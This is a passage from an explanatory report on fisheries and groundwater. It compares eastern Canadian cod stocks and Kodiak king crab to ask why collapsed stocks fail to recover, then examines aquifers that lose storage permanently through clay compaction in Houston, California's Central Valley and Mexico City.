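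In *Detecting parallel polygenic adaptation to novel evolutionary pressure in wild populations*, Reid, Star and Pinsky (2023) looked for such a change in the same data. If cod on both sides of the Atlantic had adapted to the same pressure, the same variants should have become more common in both places. The correlation between the changes in frequency in Canada from 1940 to 2013 and those in Norway over about a century was 0.08. That is small, but simulations without selection gave correlations near zero when migration was as low as it seems to be in the real populations. Small shifts in many genes can reverse fairly easily once the pressure ends. Reid and colleagues caution that a shared change in climate could have produced the same pattern, or that damage to the old DNA could have distorted it.

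Evolution therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason that Canadian cod stayed scarce. Northern cod increased 17-fold between 2005 and 2017, too fast for a stock whose growth was severely limited by genetic changes. In the southern Gulf, the spawners still produce normal numbers of young, but too many adults die.

### Shifts that stock size does not explain

The individual cases don't show how often stocks become less productive for reasons other than their own size. Vert-pre, Amoroso and colleagues (2013), in *Frequency and intensity of productivity regime shifts in marine fish stocks*, examined this question in 230 stocks. For each stock, they calculated surplus production and compared four explanations of how it varied. Production might depend on stock size, shift between high and low periods (called regimes) regardless of stock size, depend on both stock size and regime, or vary at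 random. They chose the explanation that fitted best after penalizing complexity.

Hilborn and colleagues present the results in a table alongside similar ones for recruitment (the number of young fish joining the stock) from Vert-pre's thesis, *Overfishing or environmental change*.

| Best explanation | Recruitment (share of stocks) | Surplus production (share of stocks) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental regimes alone | 50% | 27% |
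| Stock size alone | 15% | 24% |
| Both | 17% | 45% |
| Random variation | 18% | 4% |

Regimes alone best explained recruitment in more than three times as many stocks as stock size alone did, but the two were almost even for surplus production. The production figures include a correction for errors in the method. When Vert-pre and colleagues simulated stocks in which size alone mattered, the method identified only 54% of them correctly. Before the correction, regimes alone best explained production in 39% of stocks and stock size alone in 18%. After the correction, regimes still played some part in 72% of stocks, so stable productivity seems to be the exception.

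The test does not fully support the word "environmental" in the table, because it detects a jump in productivity but not its cause. Vert-pre and colleagues found no obvious match between the jumps and known shifts in ocean climate. A change in predators or prey, which fishing can cause, could produce a jump. The method could also misclassify an Allee effect as a regime shift, because its stock-size model assumes that growth per head always rises as the stock shrinks. A stock that fell into a predator pit would fit that model badly and might look as if conditions had changed.

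### Whether the change would have come without fishing

If fishing caused the change, then overfishing itself helped prevent recovery, and lighter fishing might have avoided this. Lighter fishing could only have reduced the harm if the change would have happened anyway.

For capelin, the evidence favours an outside cause. Frank and colleagues describe the stock as lightly exploited before its fall. Oceana Canada's *Capelin in Crisis* (2022) argues that overfishing made the depletion worse, and reports that offshore catches peaked at 250,000 tonnes in 1978. That would be only about 4% of a stock of 6 million tonnes, though the stock's size in 1978 is uncertain. The catch peaked more than a decade before the collapse, whereas the extreme cold came at about the time of the collapse. Fishing may have mattered more afterward, when the stock was small.

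By a rough calculation, a larger cod stock would have put the recovery about six years ahead. Between the start of 1992 and 1995, the spawning stock fell to about one thirty-fifth of its size. If a stock of 1.5 million tonnes, as in 1962, had shrunk by the same proportion, about 43,000 tonnes would have been left instead of 10,000. At the 27% yearly growth that the cod later achieved, growing from 10,000 to 43,000 tonnes takes about six years. The true benefit could be smaller, because more cod would have competed for the remaining capelin. It could be larger if unreported fishing caused part of the decline or if scarcity itself slowed the survivors' recovery. Either way, lighter fishing alone would probably not have prevented a severe decline in the early 1990s.

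Fishing can also make a stock more sensitive to environmental changes that fishing did not cause. Perälä, Olsen and Hutchings (2020), in *Disentangling conditional effects of multiple regime shifts on Atlantic cod productivity*, studied a cod population on the Norwegian coast that had declined by more than 70%. Environmental shifts did more damage when fishing was heavy and the population was already small.

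Wider evidence on this point is mixed. In *Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries*, Pélissié, Devictor and colleagues (2026) found a sudden drop in productivity in 42 of 315 stocks. In their main analysis, these drops were more likely where the sea had been warming faster, and the share of the stock that boats caught made no clear difference. But when they measured fishing relative to what each stock could sustain, rising fishing pressure was associated with the drops, especially when combined with warming. That second analysis left out a third of the stocks with a drop, so it is not conclusive either.

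A worldwide link between warming and lost productivity is also weak evidence about any one place. Pélissié and colleagues list the Newfoundland–Labrador shelf among the regions with fast warming and many sudden drops. But federal scientists blame the collapse there partly on extreme cold, and consider the recent warmth good for cod. The long-term effect of further warming is unknown.

The Namibian sardine is a better candidate for a trap. Fishing depleted the sardine, the jellyfish's main competitor, and the jellyfish may now keep sardines scarce. Evolution toward smaller fish would also be a trap, because fishing causes the change and the change persists after fishing stops. In the eastern Baltic, the loss of oxygen would have harmed the cod even without fishing, but heavy fishing left fewer cod to withstand it.

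When a stock's productivity drops, managers have to cut catches whatever the cause, because the stock can no longer replace as many fish. It is harder to decide whether they should also lower the target for recovery. A lower target makes sense if the change is permanent, but it could lead managers to accept a depleted stock as normal if the change is temporary or if fishing caused it. In the stocks that Vert-pre and colleagues studied, productivity jumped upward 160 times and downward 154 times, so low productivity is often temporary.

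## What the contrast between cod stocks shows

Five neighbouring cod stocks off eastern Canada have spent years in the critical zone, and only northern cod has left it. All five are the same species, and Canada cut fishing on each of them between 1992 and 1994, so comparing them is a little like running an experiment. A good explanation for persistent collapse should account for why one stock recovered and the other four did not.

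The table draws on federal assessments, including Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Status Update of Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) in the Northern Gulf* (2026) and *4X5Y Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2024* (2026). Natural mortality (M) is for older cod, usually those aged five and up. The limit is each stock's limit reference point (LRP).

| Stock | Restrictions on fishing | Recent catch in tonnes (share of spawning stock) | M | Spawning stock as share of limit | Trend |
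|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern (2J3KL) | Main fishery closed 1992–2024 | 28,000 (6%) | 0.26 | 228% (2026) | Growing |
| Southern Gulf (4T) | Closed 1993, 2003 and since 2009 | 31 (0.3%) | Above 0.8 | 6% (2023) | Fell until 2020, then flat |
| Northern Gulf (3Pn4RS) | Closed 1994–96, 2003 and since 2022 | 139 (0.9%) | High, no figure given | 30% (2025) | Mostly down since 2017 |
| Southern Newfoundland (3Ps) | Closed 1993–97, small quotas since 2020 | 620 (3%) | 0.31 | 40% (2026) | Near its lowest size since 2009 |
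| Southwest Nova Scotia (4X5Y) | Still open, quota cuts from about 1994 | 466 (17%) | 1.24 | 24% (2025) | Down since the 1990s |

The 40% for southern Newfoundland is a projection from January 2026 and is probably too high. Fisheries and Oceans Canada warned at the time that its model kept overestimating this stock. In November, *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (Fagan, 2026) reported preliminary data that put the stock at some of its lowest levels ever, although the department lacked its main measure of spawning fish for the year. *South Coast Cod Stock Deep in Critical Zone* (Ardis, 2026) reported that the department blamed record ocean temperatures.

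The northern Gulf figure is also uncertain. It rose from about 20% of the limit in 2024 to 30% in 2025, but the 2025 estimate comes from a smoothed survey index instead of the full population model. Fisheries and Oceans Canada considers the stock's status roughly unchanged. In its latest projections, the spawning stock had a 4% chance of growing over four years even with no catch.

### Lighter fishing

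Boats have recently taken a larger share of northern cod than of either Gulf stock, yet northern cod is the one that recovered. If fishing were the main obstacle to recovery, the most lightly fished stocks should have done best.

The history of fishing fits the contrast better. Fishing mortality on northern cod has stayed below 0.05 since 2004, longer than on any other stock in the table. Off southern Newfoundland, fishing mortality was below 0.02 during the closure of 1993–97, and the stock grew. After the fishery reopened, fishing mortality rose to 0.3 in 1999 and 2000, and the stock shrank. As late as 2014–15, boats landed 7,300 tonnes, roughly a third of the spawning stock as scientists now estimate it. Fishing mortality has been at 0.02–0.04 only since 2020, so the stock has not yet been fished lightly for long.

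Fishing also still affects the cod stock off southwest Nova Scotia. If boats fishing for cod and other bottom fish keep taking their full quota of 660 tonnes, the spawning stock has a 68–75% chance of being smaller in 2027 than in 2025. Without that catch, the chance is 39–58%.

The southern Gulf is the clear exception. Its fishery has been closed since 2009, and the stock has shrunk by two-thirds since then.

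### Small numbers

Northern cod recovered after falling to less than 1% of its 1962 peak. The southern Gulf stock has not recovered, although it was still at 28% of its 1981 peak when its fishery first closed. If small numbers keep a stock small, the stock that fell further should have had more trouble recovering. No single threshold for all cod, set as a fraction of each stock's peak, can explain both outcomes.

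Thresholds that differ from place to place could explain the contrast between cod stocks. In the southern Gulf, growing numbers of grey seals have raised the threshold. Southwest Nova Scotia may have a similar problem. Natural mortality there is 0.26 for cod aged one to four and 1.24 for older fish, so about 71% of the older fish die of natural causes each year. Grey seals returned to breed there in the early 1990s, and their colonies have grown quickly. The seals are likely eating more cod as a result, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *4X5Y Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Status Update to 2023* (2025), but nobody has shown that they cause most of the deaths.

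A predator pit fits southern Newfoundland less well. Older cod there die at almost the same rate as northern cod, and the rate is near its long-term average. The stock's problem is a shortage of young fish, which could come from an Allee effect in reproduction. But the number of young rose from 10–12 million a year in 2015–17 to about 30 million a year since 2022, while the spawning stock hardly changed. Something other than the number of spawners must have caused most of that increase, though a scarcity of spawners could still be lowering the average number of young.

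### Changed conditions

If environmental conditions explain why some cod stocks have not recovered, each stock should change with its food supply and water temperature. Northern cod increased when capelin, their prey, became more abundant, and stalled when capelin were scarce. Off southern Newfoundland, the water has warmed since 1990, and cod aged six and older weigh 57% less than fish of the same age did in the mid-1980s. Their stomach contents also suggest a shortage of food. Silver hake, which prefer warmer water, have become the most abundant fish-eating species in the survey there. The hake probably did not displace the cod, because the two species overlap little in habitat and diet.

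This explanation fits every row of the table, partly because it is so flexible. Federal scientists consider recent warmth good for northern cod and bad for the neighboring stock. That is plausible, since northern cod live in colder water, but if warming can either help or harm a stock, almost any outcome would fit. The explanation is more convincing where scientists have also measured effects on the fish, such as lower weights or emptier stomachs.

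### Problems with the comparison

The catch column leaves out some of the cod that people kill. Lobster traps off southwest Nova Scotia catch about 658 tonnes of cod a year, mostly two- and three-year-olds, and between a quarter and all of these fish die. If they all die, the lobster fishery kills more cod than the boats that fish for cod and other bottom fish. In the northern Gulf, nobody monitors the recreational catch, which is now probably a significant part of the total.

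These gaps also distort M, because population models usually count unrecorded catches as natural deaths and can also count fish that swim away as dead. Scientists' estimate of M for older cod off southwest Nova Scotia averaged 1.59 over five years before they added the lobster bycatch and switched to a new model. It is unclear how much of the drop to 1.24 is due to adding the bycatch.

The limits are not comparable either. Northern cod's limit is 40% of BMSY, while the southern Gulf's is a quarter of the estimated unfished stock. Under its old limit of 80,000 tonnes, the southern Gulf stock would be at 15% of its limit instead of 6%. The new model for southwest Nova Scotia halved that stock's limit, from 22,193 tonnes to 11,150, and under the old limit the stock would be at 12% instead of 24%. Every stock except northern cod is well below its limit under either version, so the choice of limit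 affects the ranking of the four stocks more than the main contrast.

The five stocks are also not fully independent, so they provide fewer than five separate tests. Fishers off southern Newfoundland often catch cod that were tagged in the northern Gulf, and a genetic study did not distinguish the two Gulf stocks. All five stocks declined in the same era.

### A model with sudden jumps

Sguotti, Otto and colleagues (2019), in *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery*, compared more stocks and looked for thresholds directly. They studied 19 cod stocks on both sides of the Atlantic, including northern cod and both Gulf stocks. They used a cusp model, in which random events push a stock around but it tends to return to a size where

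−Z³ + βZ + α = 0.

Z is the rescaled size of the spawning stock, α depends on fishing mortality, and β depends on sea surface temperature. If β is zero or negative, each value of α gives exactly one stock size, so a stock that shrank under heavy fishing grows back along the same path when fishing eases. If β is positive, some values of α give two stable sizes, one high and one low.

If β is 3 and heavier fishing lowers α, the stock shrinks gradually as fishing increases, until α reaches −2. At that point the high state disappears, and Z drops from 1 to −2. Easing the fishing until α is back at −1 does not reverse the drop, because the low state is still stable there. The stock jumps back up only when α passes +2. This pattern is called hysteresis, and in the model a change in temperature can create it by making β positive.

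Sixteen of the 19 fitted models passed the paper's validity checks, one of which required more than 10% of the observations to fall in the region with two stable stock sizes. Temperature was statistically significant in 13 of the 16, counting the eastern Baltic, where the researchers used the extent of oxygen-free water instead of temperature. Fishing mortality was significant in seven. Sguotti and colleagues concluded that warming had made most stocks prone to sudden jumps in size, which would explain why they stayed small after fishing fell.

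The results for the six cod stocks in and around Canadian waters are hard to interpret because the fitted model links heavier fishing to a larger stock in every case. The link is statistically significant for northern cod and Grand Bank cod. Heavy fishing does not make stocks grow, so the more likely explanation is that boats fished hard while cod were plentiful, and the closures then kept fishing light while cod were scarce. The model also found no clear effect of temperature on northern cod, so it does little to explain what held that stock back.

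The paper also reports that the cusp model fits far better than simpler ones, but the scores it compares do not seem comparable. It uses AICc, which is lower for models that fit closely and higher for models that are more complex, so lower scores are better. For the southern Gulf, the cusp model scores 92 and a linear model scores 1,128. AICc depends on the units of the data, and a score of 92 calculated in tonnes would imply typical errors of less than one tonne, which is impossible for a stock this large. The cusp score was almost certainly calculated on the rescaled axis and the linear score in tonnes, which could account for most of the gap.

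Even a valid fit would not prove that a threshold exists. Most of these stocks have had one major collapse, and the sea warmed over the same decades, so anything else that changed steadily, such as the number of seals, might fit about as well as temperature. If warmer water keeps a stock small, the sea may now support fewer cod, with no threshold involved. To clearly prove that a stock has two stable sizes, researchers would need to see it settle at both under the same fishing and environmental conditions.

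Möllmann, Cormon and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Tipping point realized in cod fishery* that this is difficult with observations alone. They studied cod in the western Baltic, where fishing mortality fell but the stock did not grow, which looks like hysteresis. But when they divided fishing mortality by the number of young fish joining the stock, the ratio had not fallen. They attribute the apparent hysteresis to a drop in productivity. Part of this result is automatic, because a shortage of young fish raises the ratio and later shrinks the stock. Still, the result shows how a loss of productivity can look like hysteresis on a graph of stock size against fishing.

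The low state in a cusp model is also not always permanent. *Resilience assessment in complex natural systems* describes a cusp model fitted to northeast Arctic cod, in which the stock jumped from the low state to the high one in about 2009, after fishing eased and the water warmed.

### King crab off Kodiak Island

Red king crab off Kodiak Island, Alaska, provide a longer test of whether a stock recovers without commercial fishing. Landings peaked at 42,800 tonnes in 1965, the stock collapsed in the early 1980s, and the commercial fishery has been closed since 1983. Each local household may still take up to three male crabs a year. The Federal Subsistence Board's *Federal Fisheries Closure Review FCR27-08* (2026) gives an estimate of 23,644 crabs for 2025, the lowest on record.

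That number is very rough because the survey caught only 30 red king crabs around Kodiak. The estimate for males of legal size fell from about 81,000 to 11,000 in one year, probably mostly by chance. But the stock has been very small for decades, and Spalinger (2026), in *Large-Mesh Bottom Trawl Survey of Crab and Groundfish*, concludes that there are still too few crabs to consider reopening the fishery.

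After more than 40 years, continued fishing is not a plausible explanation for the failure of Kodiak's red king crab to recover. Bechtol and Kruse, in *Analysis of a Stock–Recruit Relationship for Red King Crab off Kodiak Island*, tested for an Allee effect in reproduction and did not find one, although there had been fewer than a million males since 1985. They estimated that the stock was most productive at 11 to 38 million males. Their models fitted the data better when they divided the record into three periods with different productivity. Bechtol (2009), in *Abundance, Recruitment, And Environmental Forcing Of Kodiak Red King Crab*, found that fewer young crabs joined the stock when Pacific cod were abundant, and concluded that cod had probably slowed the recovery.

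This evidence favours changed conditions as the explanation, but dividing the record into periods could hide an Allee effect. If nearly all the years with few crabs fall in one period, a model can attribute poor reproduction to that period's conditions when the scarcity of crabs caused it. The cod could also be keeping the crabs in a predator pit.

Red king crab did recover in Bristol Bay, on the other side of the Alaska Peninsula. That fishery also collapsed in the early 1980s and closed in 1983, but the stock had rebuilt past its target by 2003. It later declined again. The fishery closed in 2021 and 2022 and reopened in 2023, according to Saving Seafood, an industry news site. The species can therefore recover from a collapse, so whatever is preventing recovery off Kodiak is probably local.

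### Telling a trapped stock from a slow one

The first step is to count the cod that fishing kills but catch records miss. Monitoring recreational fishing in the northern Gulf, and measuring how many cod survive being caught in lobster traps, would show how much of the "natural" mortality people could prevent. A stock that is still losing many fish this way may be neither stuck at low numbers nor naturally slow to recover.

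Once fishing is close to zero, a slow stock should grow on average, while a trapped one should not. This is simple to check with yearly surveys but takes a long time. If each survey is typically off by 30%, it takes at least nine surveys to distinguish growth of 10% a year from no growth. For growth of 3% a year it takes at least 18, and real ups and downs in the stock would make the wait longer.

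A sudden boost in numbers is more informative, because a trapped stock should keep growing once it passes its threshold, while a stock whose surroundings have changed should shrink back. The southern Gulf's recent run of good years for young cod was too small to test this.

Scientists could also look for cases where conditions improve while a stock is still small. If the stock starts growing when food returns, as northern cod did, its low numbers were not enough to stop it from growing under the new conditions, though they might have been under the old ones.

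If predators are the suspected cause, the most useful measurement is the share of the cod stock they eat at different stock sizes. If that share falls as cod increase, while the number of seals stays steady, the cod are in a predator pit. Thin fish would suggest hunger instead, while well-fed fish that die young would suggest predators or unrecorded catches.

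## Aquifers that lose the space that held the water

Groundwater does not reproduce, so an aquifer cannot have an Allee effect. Rain, snowmelt and rivers refill it at about the same rate no matter how little water is left. A depleted aquifer may even refill slightly faster, because it loses less water to springs and streams. Some aquifers still stay depleted long after people cut their pumping. They may refill slowly, seawater may have replaced the fresh water, or the ground may have compacted and have less room for water.

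### Slow refill and seawater

In the simplest model, an aquifer's refill time is the missing water divided by the yearly recharge, meaning the water that seeps in minus the water that leaks out. Suppose pumping has lowered the water table by 50 m in sand whose drainable pores make up 15% of its volume. The missing water would form a layer 7.5 m deep. If recharge is 5 cm a year, the aquifer needs 150 years without pumping to refill, but the sand can still hold as much water as before.

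Near a coast, pumping can also draw in seawater. Seawater is about 2.5% denser than fresh water, so the fresh water floats on it. In a simple coastal aquifer, the fresh water extends about 40 m below sea level for each metre the water table stands above sea level. If pumping lowers the water table from 2 m above sea level to 1 m, the seawater eventually rises from a depth of 80 m to 40 m. Water that is only 2% seawater contains about 700 mg of salt per litre, which is above the 500 mg limit that US guidelines recommend for drinking water. Raising the water table again pushes the seawater back, but only as fast as fresh water flows through the ground. This can take decades, during which the aquifer may be full of water that is too salty to drink.

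### How clay compacts

Compaction removes the space that held the water. Most wells draw on layers of sand or gravel, but these often alternate with layers of clay and silt. Fine-grained sediment makes up more than half the thickness of the aquifer system under California's Central Valley, according to the US Geological Survey's data release *Central Valley Hydrologic Model version 2 (CVHM2)* (2022).

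The water in the pores helps to hold up everything above it. Take a clay layer 100 m down, under sediment and water that weigh about 200 tonnes per square metre. If the water level is at the surface, water pressure carries 100 tonnes of this load and the clay grains carry the other 100. If pumping lowers the level by 40 m, water pressure carries only 60 tonnes and the grains have to carry 140. Karl Terzaghi, who founded the theory in the 1920s, expressed this as

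σ′ = σ − u,

where σ is the total load, u is the water pressure and σ′ is the load on the grains.

Under a small extra load, the clay compresses slightly and springs back when the water returns. But under a heavier load than they have ever carried, the tiny flat grains that make up the clay, which lie at all angles, slide past each other and settle closer together. In Maven's Notebook's *Groundwater pumping and subsidence in the Central Valley* (2014), Michelle Sneed of the USGS explains that this usually begins when the water level falls below its previous lowest point, and that the grains do not move back when the level rises. Hydrologists call the permanent compression inelastic compaction and the reversible kind elastic.

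Compaction is therefore another case of hysteresis, because each new low in the water level does damage and also lowers the level at which further damage begins. Once the clay has carried the heavier load, the water can return to that low without further harm, but only because the space is already gone.

### How far the ground sinks

The amount of sinking is a simple product:

compaction = clay thickness × specific storage × fall in water level.

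Specific storage is the fraction of its thickness that a clay layer loses for each metre the water level falls. It is much larger for inelastic compaction than for elastic compaction. If 60 m of clay has an inelastic specific storage of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per metre and the water level falls 40 m below its previous low, the ground eventually sinks 1.2 m. If the elastic value is 100 times smaller, the ground rises only 1.2 cm when the water level recovers the full 40 m.

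These values are realistic, if slightly simplified. The 2001 USGS report *Hydraulic and Mechanical Properties Affecting Ground-Water Flow and Aquifer-System Compaction* collects estimates from computer models fitted to measured sinking. The table applies the report's averages to the same 60 m of clay and 40 m fall.

| Clay | Inelastic specific storage (per metre) | Permanent sinking | Rebound if the level recovers |
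|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up example | 0.00050 | 1.2 m | 1.2 cm |
| San Joaquin Valley, 7 sites | 0.00105 | 2.5 m | 3.5 cm |
| Santa Clara Valley, 7 sites | 0.00092 | 2.2 m | 5.3 cm |
| Southern Arizona, 6 sites | 0.00031 | 0.7 m | 5.6 cm |

The example's value is near the bottom of the San Joaquin range of about 0.00046 to 0.0022, so it understates the sinking there. Its hundredfold ratio is within the usual range, which the USGS puts at 20 to more than 100. Some of the Arizona clay may have only begun to compact inelastically when researchers studied it, which would lower its average. Laboratory tests on small samples also give lower values than models do. At one San Joaquin site, the highest laboratory value was less than 40% of the model's, perhaps because drilling disturbs the samples. Even with the Arizona figures, more than 90% of the sinking is permanent.

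### Why sinking continues after pumping falls

The formula gives the final amount of sinking, which thick clay can take centuries to reach. Wells lower the pressure in the sand within days or months, but the clay beside it drains very slowly, from its outer edges inward, and each part compacts only as the pressure there falls.

A clay layer that drains from both top and bottom completes about 93% of its compaction in S(b/2)²/K years. Here b is the thickness of the layer, S is its inelastic specific storage and K measures how easily water moves vertically through it. Near Pixley, in the San Joaquin Valley, K is about 0.0009 m a year. The table uses this value and divides the 60 m of clay from the example into layers of different thickness.

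| Arrangement of the clay | Time to complete 93% of the sinking |
|---|---|
| 30 layers of 2 m | 7 months |
| 10 layers of 6 m | 5 years |
| 3 layers of 20 m | 55 years |
| 1 layer of 60 m | 490 years |

The ground ends up 1.2 m lower in every row, but doubling the thickness of a clay layer quadruples the time this takes. Damage appears almost at once in an aquifer with thin clay layers, while the ground above thick layers may have sunk only a small part of the way by the time anyone decides to pump less.

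Holding the water level steady is therefore not enough to stop the sinking. Suppose the pressure has fallen by 40 m in the sand but so far by only 10 m in the middle of the clay. Water keeps flowing from the clay into the sand until the two pressures are equal. To stop this flow at once, managers would have to raise the level in the sand by 30 m. *Development and Application of a 1D Compaction Model* (Lees and colleagues, 2022) uses 65 years of data from a small part of the San Joaquin Valley to estimate that the clay there keeps compacting for decades to centuries. It also estimates that sinking cannot be greatly reduced unless water levels recover somewhat.

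### Houston after the pumping fell

People are still pumping most depleted aquifers heavily, so we can't yet tell whether the damage would last after the overuse stopped. In *Are We Consuming Too Much Groundwater?*, Greaney, Shapiro and Wagner (2026) estimate that users draw down between three-fifths and four-fifths of the studied aquifers faster than is economically optimal, as is common when anyone may pump the water a neighbour saves. Researchers can distinguish lasting damage from continuing damage only where pumping has fallen a lot and water levels have risen.

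Parts of the Houston region had sunk by as much as 3 m when Texas created a regulator, the Harris-Galveston Subsidence District, in 1975. The district made users switch to river water. *A Century (1906‐2024) of Groundwater and Land Subsidence Studies in Greater Houston* (Turco, Greuter and Wang, 2025) reports that groundwater pumping in the district's two counties fell by 43% between 1976 and 2023, although total water use rose by 44%.

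Around the Johnson Space Center, southeast of Houston, the water level began to rise in the mid-1970s, but the ground kept sinking until the 1990s. A delay of about two decades is what we would expect from thick clay. Instruments in deep boreholes there have measured the compaction directly since 1962, so the delay is well documented. The land has since begun to rise slightly, but it will not rise far, because elastic (reversible) compaction accounts for less than a tenth of the region's sinking.

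The wider region has permanently lost about 12 km³ of space for water, equal to roughly eight years of the two counties' present water use. About 65% of this loss came before 1979, and the rest has come since. The later loss is partly delayed compaction and partly new compaction caused by wells drilled as Houston grew to the north and west. Turco and colleagues list the regulator as their affiliation, so they have some reason to present its work favourably, but the borehole records do not depend on their judgement.

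### California's Central Valley

The San Joaquin Valley, the southern two-thirds of the Central Valley, has sunk more than almost anywhere else. The ground near Mendota fell by nearly 9 m between 1925 and 1977. In the early 1970s, canals began to bring in more river water. *Aquifer-System Characterization by Integrating Data from the Subsurface and from Space* (Sneed and Brandt, 2014) describes how farmers then pumped less, water levels recovered and the sinking slowed in some areas.

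The improvement lasted until farmers went back to pumping groundwater. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study finds land sinking at record pace in San Joaquin Valley* (2024), rapid sinking resumed in the drought of 2007–09 and continued through two more droughts. Lees and Knight (2024) calculated that the valley lost 14 km³ of ground volume between 2006 and 2022. The same loss took 24 years in the earlier monitoring period, so the recent rate was about 50% higher.

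Pumping in the mid-20th century probably still causes some of the recent sinking. But the timing suggests that new pumping is the main cause, since the sinking slowed when canal water arrived and sped up when droughts cut that water off. The San Joaquin Valley is therefore more like a fish stock that is still being fished than one that fails to recover after fishing stops.

Before 2021, the Sacramento Valley, to the north, had sunk much less, and California had not listed any part of it as critically overdrafted. In *Abrupt transition to irreversible damage in the overdrafted Sacramento Valley aquifer system*, Larochelle, Chanard and colleagues (2026) compared satellite measurements of ground height with records from about 2,500 wells. From 2016 to 2020 the ground mostly rose and fell with the water level, as expected from elastic compaction. In 2021, during a drought, large areas began to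 sink much faster, by up to 50 cm a year in places. The researchers estimate that the permanent loss of space rose fivefold, from 0.04 to 0.2 km³ a year.

The well records would not have been a warning of the permanent sinking. Larochelle and colleagues looked at 241 wells with long records and found that 70% of those that reached a new low in 2021–22 were in places with no rapid permanent sinking, while 54% of the wells that did not reach a new low were in places where the ground was sinking rapidly.

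The rule about the previous low still holds, but it applies to the pressure in the clay itself, and irrigation wells mostly measure the sand and gravel. Even after a century of pumping, the pressure in the middle of a thick clay layer may never have fallen to the old lows, because the water level in the sand recovered before the clay had time to drain. A later drought can then compact that clay for the first time, even if the water level in the sand stays above its record low. The threshold measured in wells therefore understates the risk of compaction in the places with the most clay.

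The estimate of permanent loss is less certain than the change in 2021. Larochelle and colleagues subtract the elastic sinking expected from the water level and treat the rest as permanent. Their evidence is that the ground did not spring back when water levels rose in late 2021, but that was only one winter in the middle of a drought. They expect wetter years to end most of the new damage, though thick clay would keep compacting for years afterward. Claudia Faunt of the USGS told Eos, a science magazine, that the state should consider whether areas losing storage permanently need stricter classification.

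### Mexico City

Mexico City stands on the bed of a drained lake, over clay that compresses very easily. *Over a Century of Sinking in Mexico City* (Chaussard, Havazli and colleagues, 2021) combines 115 years of ground surveys with satellite data. It shows that parts of the city sink by as much as 50 cm a year, and that the rates have hardly changed since at least 1950. IFLScience's *Mexico City is sinking faster than ever* reports the paper's forecast that the clay, now 17% thinner than it was originally, will eventually be 30% thinner, and that the city could sink up to 30 m more over about 150 years.

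ScienceAlert reports that Mexico City ended groundwater drilling in the 1950s and has kept sinking at about the same rate. The city would be the most extreme known case of damage outlasting its cause if all pumping had stopped then, but pumping continued elsewhere in the basin. Eos' *Groundwater pumping is causing Mexico City to sink* describes a satellite study of 2014–2021 that found pumping to be the main driver of the sinking. OPB's *Mexico City is sinking so quickly, it can be seen from space* (2026) also attributes the sinking to extensive pumping, along with urban development.

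If the pressure beneath the clay had dropped once and then stayed constant, the sinking should have slowed as the clay drained. Its constant rate for 70 years suggests that the pressure kept falling. The sinking probably comes from both this continued fall and the slow draining of the clay, which is so thick that it would probably keep sinking for a long time even without pumping. Chaussard and colleagues think the sinking will persist unless water levels return to shallow depths, and that even then the city would regain very little of its lost height and the clay very little of its lost storage.

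Pumping has also reversed the flow of water under the city. Water used to rise through the rock under natural pressure, but by 2020, according to Eos' *The looming crisis of sinking ground in Mexico City*, the water level was so low that polluted water was flowing down into the aquifer. This pollution, like seawater entering a coastal aquifer, could spoil the supply for a long time even if the amount of water recovered.

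### The worldwide loss

*Global land subsidence mapping reveals widespread loss of aquifer storage capacity* (Hasan, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimates that compaction destroys about 17 km³ of storage a year worldwide, with bounds of 11.5 and 22 km³. China, the United States and Iran account for most of the loss. Few countries measure sinking land systematically, so the researchers trained a machine learning model on satellite maps of 47 regions and a set of coastal measurements. The model predicted sinking everywhere else from rainfall, soil moisture, irrigation, clay and similar data.

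Hasan and colleagues call this a first-order estimate. The model sorts each place into one of three classes and treats anything below 1 cm a year as no sinking, so it misses slow losses over wide areas. It also predicts too much sinking in parts of Spain and on the High Plains of the United States. It estimates clay from the top 2 m of soil and the overall thickness of loose sediment, although the clay that compacts is often far deeper.

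*Continental water storage trends and budgets* (2026) uses satellite measurements of changes in gravity to estimate that the regions losing groundwater lost about 103 km³ a year between 2002 and 2023. Gains elsewhere, largely in Africa, reduce the net loss to 27 km³ a year. If this estimate and the earlier one are both about right, permanent compaction equals roughly a sixth of the water lost in the declining regions. The space that held the rest is still there, so most of the depletion should be reversible in principle, even if the refill is slow.

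### Aquifers that recovered

Water levels can also rise again. Jasechko, Seybold and colleagues (2024) analysed 170,000 monitoring wells in 1,693 aquifer systems in *Rapid groundwater decline and some cases of recovery in aquifers globally*. Levels this century have fallen by at least 10 cm a year in 36% of the systems and risen by at least that much in 6%, according to Scimex's *Groundwater may be rapidly declining in aquifers globally*.

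Some of the systems also had records from the 1980s and 1990s. In 16% of these, an earlier decline had reversed, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Global groundwater depletion is accelerating, but is not inevitable*. That is half the share expected if the trends in the two periods were unrelated. Declines therefore tend to persist, most likely because the pumping continues.

*Global cases of groundwater recovery after interventions* (Jasechko, 2026) reviewed 67 cases where groundwater levels rose. In 81% of them, users had switched at least partly to another source of water, and two-thirds of the cases combined several kinds of measures. UC Santa Barbara's *Why some regions are winning the fight against groundwater depletion* describes Beijing, where the water table had fallen by more than 20 m in places by 2000. The government built canals from the wetter south, used more recycled water and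 banned industrial pumping from the deep aquifers. Levels have begun to rise, and springs that had dried up are flowing again. The ground in and around the city is still sinking, but more slowly.

Other recoveries relied more on rules. In Bangkok, limits on pumping reversed the groundwater declines of the 1980s and 1990s, according to Cosmos' *Groundwater resources are declining but direct interventions can help*. Scientific American's *Groundwater Is Declining Globally, but There Are Hopeful Exceptions* reports that in Union County, Arkansas, the water level in the part of the aquifer where it had fallen most steeply is now 36 m higher than in 2004.

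The clay in California's Santa Clara Valley is almost as compressible as the San Joaquin Valley's (see the earlier table), and downtown San Jose sank by about 4 m. Imported water and deliberate recharge then raised the water level. The sinking had practically stopped by about 1970 and has not resumed on anything like the old scale. The two valleys differ more in what people did after the imported water arrived than in their clay.

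Some recoveries do not last. The aquifer under Green Bay, Wisconsin, recovered for a while after the city built a pipeline from Lake Michigan in 1957, but demand then grew and the water level fell for decades, until the region built a second pipeline in 2006. *Navigating the Growing Prospects and Growing Pains of Managed Aquifer Recharge* (2025) concludes that deliberate recharge could stabilise few, if any, overpumped basins by itself, and that it works best alongside strict limits on pumping.

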